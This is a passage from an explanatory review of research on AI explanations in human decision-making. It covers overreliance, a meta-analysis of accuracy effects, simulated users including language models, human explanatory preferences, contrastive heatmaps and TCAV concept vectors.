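The team is now more accurate than the AI, although neither the AI nor the officer has become better at the task. But if the officer decides alone in only a third of the weak cases, and those cases are typical of the weak cases, the change affects 10% of all cases. Accuracy in those cases rises by 25 percentage points, so overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points instead of 7.5.

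To complete the example, suppose that someone who used everything in the file perfectly would be right 90% of the time.

| How the decisions are made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same answer for every applicant | 50% |
| AI followed in every case | 80% |
| Officer decides a third of the weak cases | 82.5% |
| AI's answer reversed in every weak case | 83% |
| Officer decides all the weak cases | 87.5% |
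| Everything in the file used perfectly | 90% |

The best attainable value is 90 − 50 = 40 points. The value beyond what the officer already uses is 90 − 80 = 10 points, because the officer already gains the other 30 by following the AI. The effect on the officer is 7.5 points in the good case and 2.5 in the disappointing one. A researcher who measured only the 2.5 points might conclude that the signal was nearly useless, when the officer was ignoring it most of the time.

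With two possible answers, advice that is right 45% of the time is wrong 55% of the time, so the officer could gain 3 points from the signal alone by reversing the AI's answer without opening the file. The other 4.5 points come from looking at the file. An explanation can therefore be useful even when it gives little information about the right answer, if it gets people to use their own knowledge in the right cases.

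It can also do harm by getting people to decide alone in the wrong cases. Suppose the signal makes the officer nervous about the AI in general, so the officer also decides alone in one in seven of the strong cases, with the same 70% accuracy. Accuracy would then fall by 25 points in another 10% of all cases, which would cancel the 2.5-point gain from the weak cases.

### Applying the framework to earlier experiments

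Guo and colleagues reanalysed the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues and an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews. In the hotel experiment, people were poor at recognising fake reviews, and without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the best attainable value. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

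On the beer and book reviews, the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Most of the explanations there contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the failure if applied beforehand. But they made this claim after the results were known, and the prediction is based on the value of the explanations by themselves. As the loan example shows, that value can leave out most of the benefit when an explanation works by directing attention.

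The ceiling is also hard to estimate for text and images. Nearly every review is unique, so a program could memorise the right answer for each and appear to be an ideal decision-maker. To prevent this, the researchers put similar cases into groups and calculated the payoffs for the groups. The results depend partly on how they grouped the cases.

Even so, the framework suggests testing people without explanations first, which is sensible and takes little effort. If they already use most of the information in the cases, a large experiment on explanations is unlikely to show much improvement.

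### The average effect across experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people made correct decisions in classification tasks and had a separate comparison group. To put different tasks on one scale, Haag divided each difference in accuracy by the standard deviation of people's scores.

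| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI advice against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around the average, 0.52 means about 5 extra points of accuracy and 0.09 means less than 1. People do better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. A study that compares explained advice only with no help can't show that the explanations had any effect.

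Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the experiment began. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it was no longer statistically significant. The ratings were also fairly lenient, because a study could count as low-risk without having published its analysis plan in advance.

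The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for contrasting cases, with wide margins of error for the last two. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. That is plausible, but the analysis did not measure fit.

The explanations that researchers have usually tested mostly had small effects. The average near zero doesn't seem to hide many large successes and equally large failures. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, and most of the variation between studies disappeared.

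The result is somewhat harder to interpret because the comparison groups differed. In some studies they saw only the AI's answer, and in others they also saw a confidence score, which did well against explanations in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, and those in which explanations came only after the task, to help people learn. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show whether explanations improve people's later decisions.

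### Wrong explanations and unearned confidence

Wrong explanations can make decisions worse. Baer and colleagues describe a study in which Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with an AI's help and gave some of them explanations that didn't match the picture. Accuracy fell, especially among people who weren't bird experts. They were presumably less able than experts to notice that an explanation didn't fit the bird.

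Spitzer and colleagues ran a similar study in which people classified buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI and written explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy while they worked with the AI. People who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse when they later classified buildings without the AI, so these explanations can harm later decisions too.

Explanations can also improve people's own skill at a task. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had a system predict the answer a person was likely to give and explain how the AI's choice differed from it. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' skill more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and participants' decisions with the AI were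 no less accurate.

Explanations can make people more confident in their decisions even when they don't make those decisions worse. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving fraud, credit, income or health risks in pregnancy. They saw the model's risk score and, in most cases, one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a missing input. Every explanation had the same layout, with a bar chart of the four largest contributions and short reasons in words.

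None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy over the risk score alone. Three of them clearly raised people's confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. The researchers warn that this could lead to automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine too readily.

That is a reasonable worry, but the study doesn't establish it. Someone can also feel more confident about overruling the model, and confidence ratings don't show how often people accepted wrong advice. The accuracy results were also imprecise. For the version with the best result, the data are compatible with anything from about 20% lower to about 70% higher odds of a correct decision. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, so the study is weak evidence of how experienced staff would react.

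### Designs that reduced overreliance

The apartment experiments are evidence against the general conclusion that explanations mostly persuade people, whether or not the AI is right. A two-sentence warning about an unusual layout made people correct the model's mistakes more. It worked by pointing out what was strange about the apartment, without giving any reason for the model's price. A system can only give such a warning if it can recognise unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this.

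Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's advice. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey, describes "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that push people to reason about the AI's explanation instead of following it by default. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that these features can reduce overreliance. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this, since showing the formula no longer did harm when people had already made their own estimates. These features take time and effort to use, so they suit occasional important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones a day.

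People can also learn in advance where an AI tends to fail. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave participants descriptions of groups of cases that the AI often got wrong. Joint accuracy improved, mainly because participants unexpectedly followed the AI more often in all the other cases. They corrected its mistakes in the described groups only some of the time. In the loan example, this would mean gaining more from trusting the strong advice than from overruling the weak advice.

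Explanations of a single decision may work best when they make the advice easy to check. Finding the way through a maze is slow, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people decide only if they allow this kind of checking. Most explanations don't allow it. For example, a heatmap over a review shows which words the model relied on, but the reader still has to read the review to check the answer. Fok and Weld also cite a 2023 paper titled *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, so overreliance is not an inevitable effect of explanations.

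Users also have to be able to carry out the check. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports that human-AI teams made better decisions when explanations let people compare an image with similar ones. But the birds that misled the most people were close lookalikes, such as a California gull that the AI had labelled a western gull. Comparing images doesn't help people who can't tell the two species apart.

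Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to make the advice verifiable. Nothing in a loan file can prove that an applicant will repay, so the officer can't check the advice the way someone can check a maze route for crossed walls. The officer in the worked example couldn't verify any of the AI's answers, but still gained 7.5 points by learning which ones to doubt.

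## Can simulated users replace people in these tests?

Testing explanations on people is slow, and the cost adds up. With 50 people per group, a comparison of 20 explanation methods on one task needs 1,000 participants, and nobody can take the test a second time as a beginner. A simulated user is a program or language model that takes a participant's place. It can take the test thousands of times, with every method, and other researchers can run it again to check the result. Researchers have tried four kinds:

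- a machine-learning model that learns to do the participants' task from the information they would see
- a cognitive model that imitates how people read an explanation, including what they forget
- a model that learns from people's ratings and predicts how they would rate a new explanation
- a language model that receives the participants' instructions and answers for them

### Testing whether the information is there

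Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, used trained models, which they call agents, to find out whether an explanation contains the information that a task requires. In one task, a pricing model set the price of a piece of furniture from its height and length. Participants had to say whether making the piece longer would raise its price. The simulation had three steps:

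1. The researchers generated examples that paired everything a participant would see (measurements, price and explanation) with the right answer. They used many different pricing models, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising one.
2. They trained a separate agent for each kind of explanation, and one without explanations.
3. They tested the agents on new examples and compared their accuracy.

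They then gave the same task to 80 online workers, 20 per condition. In the table, GAM is a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME was the only explanation that helped the agents, as it was for people. But the agents were almost perfect with it, while people averaged 69%, because many people worked out how to use the scores and others never did. Agents' accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of people's accuracy, and small differences between agents may mean nothing. In a second task, spotting a fault in a model's training data, agents did somewhat better with LIME than with the model's predictions alone (76% against 67%), but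 people showed no significant difference.

A third comparison, with Hase and Bansal's results, is less convincing than it looks. Agents and people both did best with LIME, then Anchor, then no explanation, but each agent saw an explanation of the same output it had to predict. Hase and Bansal had designed their forward test to avoid this.

A high score for an agent shows that the information is present and that a learner can extract it from labelled examples, but people may still miss it. In pilot studies, participants struggled when items had three or more measurements, so Chen and colleagues cut the number to two. When the instructions said that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price, many people wrongly assumed that increasing the measurement would raise the price. The agents could not make this mistake because they never read the instructions.

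A low score from a simulated user is often more useful than a high one, because people are unlikely to find information that an explanation doesn't contain. For example, when agents had to detect whether an image classifier had learned from wrong labels, they succeeded more than 95% of the time using its predictions, but only 50% to 65% of the time using heatmaps. People in an earlier study of the same kind of fault had also relied on the predictions. But agents can also score low because of their own limitations. On the training-data task, an agent with a different design scored 57.9%, compared with 99.8% for the original, and needed 4.5 times as much data to catch up. Before dropping an explanation, a researcher should try more than one kind of agent and consider whether users have knowledge that the agent lacks.

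### Modelling how people read attributions

An agent that learns the best use of an explanation can't show how people misuse one. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, built a cognitive model to do this. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI's verdicts, such as the quality of a wine, from five facts about each case. Some explanations were attributions, with bars pointing towards either verdict. Others showed only how important each fact was. The students used four strategies:

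- They relied on a few facts that seemed to matter in general and ignored the explanation.
- They looked at the facts marked as most important in this case and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- They added up the evidence for each verdict, mostly from the longest bars.
- They looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the facts. This is a mistake, because a fact's importance depends on its value.

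CoAX has a version for each strategy. When a strategy depends on remembered cases, each case gets a weight:

weight = e^(−α × distance) / √(time since the case)

The distance measures how much the old case differs from the new one, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A case from four steps ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from one step ago, and sufficiently old cases don't count at all. The probability of predicting a verdict is the share of the total weight on cases with that verdict.

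The researchers fitted CoAX to 335 online participants, after a comprehension test had excluded another 165. Each person had two sessions, with 10 practice cases followed by 18 predictions with explanations and 18 without. For each set of 18 answers, the researchers kept the strategy that fitted best. They compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning models, which they trained on the practice cases and tuned to each person's answers.

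The paper reports fit as an average log-likelihood, which converts to the probability that a model typically assigned to the person's actual answer. For CoAX, this was about 63% when people had no explanations, 68% with importance scores and 73% with attributions. The best of the other models reached 56%, 55% and 65%, and random guessing would give 50%.

CoAX fitted better, but the researchers measured the fit on the same answers they had used to choose the strategy and its settings, which gives a more flexible model an advantage. They also report a score that penalises extra settings, where lower is better. For attributions, CoAX scored 25.7 and a small neural network scored 21.3, so the network did better on this measure, although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best. A stronger test would fit CoAX to a person's first session and use it to predict the second.

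CoAX is more useful for working out why an explanation succeeds or fails. When participants predicted how an AI would classify forests, they were right 95% of the time with attributions on the screen. Without them, the same people were right 57% of the time, about the same as people who had never seen an explanation (58%). The simulated users showed a similar drop, from 96% to 56%. People could get the answer by adding up the bars, but they learned almost nothing about the model from doing so. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoAX to form hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still need real users.

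### Predicting what people will like

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024; presented at the AAAI conference in 2026) introduces PASTA, a system designed to automate people's ratings of explanations. It covers 20 ways of explaining image classifiers. Fourteen produce heatmaps, and six list concepts, such as "wheel" or "pointed arch", that contributed to the output.

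Twenty-four annotators in India, whom the team had trained for the task, rated 21,100 explanations of 1,000 images. Five of them rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions. Four questions were about whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand and whether people from different backgrounds would understand it. The other two were about how much the explanation changed when the image did. This produced 633,000 ratings, but they represent the tastes of only 24 people aged 19 to 37.

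The annotators generally preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts. They tended to like methods that alter the image and check how the model's output changes, and LIME and SHAP were among their most frequent favourites.

To automate the ratings, the researchers used an existing model that handles both images and text to convert each explanation, either a heatmap laid over its photograph or a sentence listing the concepts, into a set of numbers. They then trained a small network to predict the most common of the five ratings from those numbers. They tested it on images and explanation methods left out of the training data, which is a demanding and sensible check because developers would want to score new methods.

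The best version's predictions correlated at 0.50 with the actual ratings of whether an explanation matched the annotator's own, but at only 0.25 with the ratings of how easy it was to understand. Individual annotators' ratings correlated at 0.84 and 0.72 with the most common rating, although these figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own rating helped determine the most common one.

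The researchers also compared PASTA with an earlier benchmark of human expectations and reported consistent rankings of three methods, but the rankings matched only in placing guided backpropagation last. The benchmark put RISE ahead of Grad-CAM, while PASTA put Grad-CAM very slightly ahead.

Even a perfect version of PASTA would only predict how people rate explanations, and none of its annotators had to predict a model's output or make a decision with the model's help. In the meal experiment, a program trained on decision-makers' preferences would have recommended the explanations that led them to accept more wrong advice. The PASTA annotators' ratings were also almost unrelated to fidelity, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.11 across all six questions and several ways of altering the images.

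Kazmierczak and colleagues changed RISE to consider the predicted user rating when choosing heatmaps. When they gave this rating moderate weight, the heatmaps marked objects a little more precisely. When it was the only criterion, the heatmaps highlighted spurious regions and left out others.

A language model can also give the ratings. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had one score explanations for eight qualities while taking the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.69. One of the qualities was faithfulness, but the language model saw only the explanation and some details of the case. It couldn't run the model being explained to check, so its faithfulness score really measured plausibility.

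### Language models as participants

A language model can take the test itself instead of rating explanations. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did this with written explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP values into short narratives, using a procedure whose output had scored well for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then took the test, with no human participants.

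In one task, the judges had to say whether a forecast was reliable. In half of the cases, the researchers had corrupted the input by making past consumption too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones.

| Correct judgements | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input: "reliable" | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted input: "unreliable" | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The narratives made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, which halved the share of bad forecasts they caught. The narratives described the corrupted data accurately but presented it as if it made sense.

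Narratives made no significant difference to accuracy on the other four tasks, which included predicting the size of the forecast's error and how the forecast would respond to changed inputs. In the placebo test, judges were right 45.0% of the time without a narrative, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with a placebo written for a different week. Confidence rose slightly with both kinds of narrative, though the rise with the placebo was not quite statistically significant.

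This is good evidence that a high quality score doesn't guarantee usefulness, at least for these two judges. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the gap would be larger with people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text. They could be right, but a person who knows that heating bills rise in winter might also have noticed the strange inputs.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five published studies to compare 14 language models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, with people. The tasks were improving a classifier, learning from explanations, making decisions with an AI, judging advice to rejected loan applicants, and saying whether a recommendation made a film appealing. The average correlation between the models' rankings and the human results was 0.65.

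That is encouraging, but three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three items have six possible orders, so a random order has a one-in-six chance of matching the human order exactly and an even chance of correlating positively with it. All 14 models were also compared with the same human ranking, so their agreement isn't 14 independent confirmations. In the learning study, people averaged 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% with the three kinds of training. With scores this close, another group of people might well have produced a different order.

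Success on one task didn't carry over to others either. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human ranking exactly on the learning and decision tasks, but its ranking had a correlation of −0.5 with the human one on the task of improving a classifier. In another decision task, classifying text, the models did so well without explanations that there was little room for explanations to help.

### What a substitute has to match

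Equal average accuracy is weak evidence that a simulated user behaves like a person. Suppose both are right on 70% of yes-or-no items, but their mistakes are unrelated. They will give the same answer only when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

A researcher therefore needs to compare answers item by item and check whether agreement is well above 58%. People don't always agree with each other either, so their rate of agreement is a fair target. When Hase and colleagues made this comparison, the language model T5 agreed only weakly with human observers.

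A simulated user should make the same kinds of mistakes as people. A person who accepts wrong advice five times and a simulated user that rejects right advice five times can have the same accuracy, but only the person is overreliant. A designer who used that simulation to reduce overreliance would instead be correcting underreliance, a problem that users don't have. The simulated user should also respond to placebo explanations as people do.

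For choosing between explanations, the ranking may be enough. Kenny and colleagues show that a simulation can be badly wrong about scores and still rank two explanations correctly. This is certain if

difference between the simulation's two errors < difference between people's two scores

Suppose people score 70% with one explanation and 60% with another, while simulated users score 90% and 85%. The simulated scores are too high by 20 and 25 points, but they still rank the explanations correctly because the errors differ by only 5 points, less than the 10-point gap between people's scores. If people scored 64% and 60%, the same errors would give simulated scores of 84% and 85%, and the ranking would be wrong. Simulated users are therefore least dependable for comparing explanations that help people about equally, which is where researchers would otherwise need the most participants.

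A simulation can also correlate highly with people's results and still get the interesting comparison wrong. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether open language models, mostly older and smaller than the leading ones, would rely on an AI's answer as often as people did. The answers covered five subjects and sounded confident, moderately confident or unsure. One model's reliance rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's, but were off by 31 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 20 points.

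Assuming no differences between subjects and using people's average rate for each level of confidence would have given an average error of 4.6 points and a rank correlation of 0.94. The model had mostly picked up the obvious fact that people rely more on confident answers. Wang and Hu estimate that two human studies of the same size would differ by about 3.5 points, which is a better standard than a correlation alone.

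Simulated users that match people on one task may not match them on the next. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that language models' answers diverged from people's when small changes of wording greatly altered a question's meaning. They advise checking against human responses for every new application. That removes much of the saving, but a team with 20 candidate explanations could still use simulated users to choose four or five for a human study. The team should also include one or two of the rejected explanations, because otherwise it can't find out whether the simulation screens out explanations that help people.

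## What makes an explanation fit the way people think?

Designers can learn from experiments that an explanation doesn't help, but not what to offer instead. They can get some ideas from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and argued that most researchers who build explanations for AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good one.

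### What people ask, and which answers they like

When people ask why an event happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else, even when they don't mention the alternative. They rarely want to know everything that led to it. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, the answer must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

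The refused loan applicant might ask why a neighbour got a loan. Suppose the neighbour has the same debt but earns $70,000, and so scores 28 instead of 4. Both lost 20 points for the postcode, so by Lipton's rule the answer is income, which accounts for the whole 24-point gap. In the earlier comparison, with an approved applicant from elsewhere, the postcode accounted for most of the gap. Both explanations are true, but only the one based on income answers the applicant's question about the neighbour.

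People sometimes want more than the difference, though. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people preferred a set of causes sufficient to produce the effect over the single factor that differed. For the applicant, that set would be an income of $46,000 and a listed postcode, since the applicant would pass without the postcode penalty.

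People also explain an event by selecting a few of its many causes. Miller describes a story about a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long but involves over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention one or two. They favour causes that were abnormal or intentional. People say the space shuttle Challenger exploded "because of faulty seals", not because the air contains oxygen, although the explosion needed both. People also find causes more satisfying than statistics alone. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be content to hear that most students got the same mark.

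People also tend to prefer simpler explanations. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (Lombrozo, 2016) reviews experiments in which people explained a patient's symptoms by either one disease or two. When both explanations were equally likely, most people chose the single disease. The two-disease explanation had to be ten times as likely before most people chose it. But when experimenters stated the probability of each complete explanation, people chose the more likely one. Simplicity seems to matter most when people are unsure of the odds, although Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that some preference for it remained after statistical controls.

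People prefer explanations that leave fewer causes unexplained. For example, depression can cause poor appetite and insomnia, which in turn cause weight loss and fatigue. People preferred explanations with this structure to ones that left out the root cause, even though including it raises the number of causes from two to three. They also prefer a general explanation that covers more of the observations, such as pregnancy for someone with nausea, weight gain and fatigue.

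These preferences can mislead people. In one experiment that Lombrozo describes, people who had to explain why each item belonged to its category were better at finding a subtle rule that covered every item. When there was no such rule, they learned more slowly and made more mistakes than people who didn't have to explain, apparently because they kept looking for one. Adding irrelevant neuroscience also made bad psychological explanations seem better to non-experts. An AI explanation could likewise mislead people by giving a simple rule for a model whose behavior is more complicated.

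### Turning the preferences into tests

It is therefore not enough to check that an explanation has the features people like. Each preference has to become a criterion that an explanation could fail:

| Preference | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The explanation separates the output from the alternative the user had in mind | Ask users what they expected, then have them predict which changes would produce it |
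| Few causes | Leaving out the other causes doesn't hurt performance | Give different groups the short and full versions and compare their predictions |
| Simplicity | One underlying cause works as well as a list of its effects | Include cases where the simple account gives the wrong prediction |
| Generality | The explanation holds beyond the case it came from | Explain some cases and test people on others |

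An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, which Miller describes, shows why the test for few causes is necessary. People used a program that recommended songs and saw explanations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the causes they included. They understood the program best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although they thought complete but less accurate explanations had a better balance of benefits and drawbacks. Completeness mattered more than accuracy, so a designer who included only one or two causes because people usually mention that many could make the program harder to understand.

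The test for contrast can be hard to apply because users often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Miller suggests asking for it where possible, or inferring it from what would normally have happened. A loan system could let applicants choose whom to compare themselves with, as far as privacy allows.

### Heatmaps for different questions

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of contrast to image classifiers. It sorts heatmaps by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class, such as husky, or a group, such as dog. Fur texture might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not help explain why the classifier labelled the picture a dog instead of a cat.

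Most heatmap methods start from the model's score for one class. To make a contrastive heatmap, the researchers apply the same method to the difference between two scores, and for a group they use the sum of its members' scores. They then test the result much as the deletion score does, by blacking out the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. Each of their four metrics is the area under a curve of probabilities during this process. In the formulas, A is the predicted class and B is the alternative:

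- Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS), for "why sports car and not convertible?": probability of A − probability of B. The heatmap marks evidence for B over A, so removing it should increase A's lead.
- Class Group Contrastivity (CGC), for "why sports car and not another car?": ½ × (fall in A's probability + average rise among the other cars).
- Pointwise Group Score (PGS), for "why car?": average fall in probability among all the car classes.
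- Contrastive Group Score (CGS), for "why car and not truck?": ½ × (average fall among the cars + average rise among the trucks).

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.60 for sports car and 0.30 for convertible. A good heatmap of the evidence for convertible might mark the open roof. If blacking out the roof changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.10, this step contributes a gap of 0.65 to the CCS. If a useless heatmap marks the sky instead, blacking that out leaves the gap at 0.30. But if the classifier had started at 0.95 and 0.01, blacking out the sky would leave a gap of about 0.94. CCS doesn't subtract the starting gap, so a heatmap can score well without marking any evidence for convertible, as long as it leaves the evidence for sports car alone.

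The study covered four networks (two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a newer design) and three collections of photographs, ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. It tested five methods on each type of network. One method, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), was tested on both types, so there were nine methods in total, not the ten the paper reports. IIA extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network. Score-CAM is related to Grad-CAM but doesn't use gradients. The table gives the results for one convolutional network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet.

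| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 | 11.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 | 20.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 | 18.5 |

IIA ranked first in all 48 comparisons, across every new metric, network and collection. On the transformers, the Transformer Attribution method consistently ranked second. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop IIA. When IIA ranked third on an older contrastive metric, Elisha and colleagues took this as a sign that the older metric was flawed, which assumes that IIA should have ranked first.

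The ranking is also close to the one from the ordinary deletion score, with only two pairs of adjacent methods swapped. Someone using the new metrics here would rarely have chosen a different method, though the metrics may measure something different in principle.

The group scores are harder to interpret. Every group has at least five classes, and a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the average fall within a group can't exceed 0.20. If the reported scores are percentages, as they appear to be, the published formula can't produce a PGS of 46. The researchers may have added the falls instead of averaging them. This discrepancy may not affect how methods rank on one metric, but it undermines the paper's conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because that conclusion compares scores between metrics.

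The classification is still useful, because without a stated question, people have to guess what a heatmap is comparing. But nobody tested whether contrastive heatmaps help users. Like the earlier fox heatmaps, a contrastive one wouldn't show what about the ears mattered.

### Explaining with concepts

A concept is a property that people have a word or idea for, such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to measure how much a concept affects a network's output, even if nobody trained the network to recognise that concept. The method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works on the activations of one layer, which are the numbers the layer computes from an image. For "striped" and "zebra", it has four steps:

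1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the layer's activations for each.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the network's raw score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
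4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

In symbols, the sensitivity in step 3 is

sensitivity = gradient of the zebra score · v

where v is the concept vector, scaled to a length of 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This resembles a pixel's gradient, except that the change is towards "more striped" instead of towards a brighter pixel.

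Suppose the layer has only two activations. They average (5, 4) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for random ones. If both sets are equally spread out in all directions, the best boundary is at right angles to the line between the averages. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs then give:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" |
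|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

Moving photograph 1's activations by 0.1 in the striped direction would raise its zebra score by about 0.22. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score does not depend on how large the sensitivities are, so photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1.

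Unlike a heatmap, this method describes a whole class with one number and a word the user chose. But the user has to think of the right word. If the network relied on the shape of the mane and nobody tested "mane", the method wouldn't reveal it.

### Do concepts help people more than heatmaps or examples?

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts and then base their answer on that list. Users can correct a concept with a slider and see whether the answer changes. In one study, 12 people with dermatology expertise each judged ten images. In another, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recognised the cards and recommended moves. They were split into eight groups, some with no explanations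 and others with concepts, sliders or heatmaps.

People's choices matched the model's more closely with concept explanations, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Closer agreement can also mean overreliance, and Furby and colleagues found that trust was sometimes misplaced. The blackjack study had about 13 people per group, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The researchers concluded that people needed to interact with the model repeatedly to understand it, but only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them.

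Furby and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people favoured concept explanations and three in which they did not. Concepts have worked better for repairing a model. When the data had changed since training, people who chose which concepts to remove from a model did better than random removal and almost as well as automatic methods. In this task a developer can act on a concept directly, whereas a blackjack player still has to decide whether the recommendation is right.

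Some newer studies test the concepts themselves. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a concept highlighted in one image with sets of example images and named the concepts they recognised. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 participants judged concepts from example images, with and without heatmaps on them. Such tests can rule out concepts that nobody recognises, but someone can name a concept correctly without knowing how it affects the model's answer.

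Feature visualisation is another way to make a network's contents recognisable. A program starts with an image, such as random noise, and repeatedly changes it to activate one unit of the network as strongly as possible. The result might look like a mass of dog fur or wheels. A simpler alternative is to show real photographs that strongly activate the unit.

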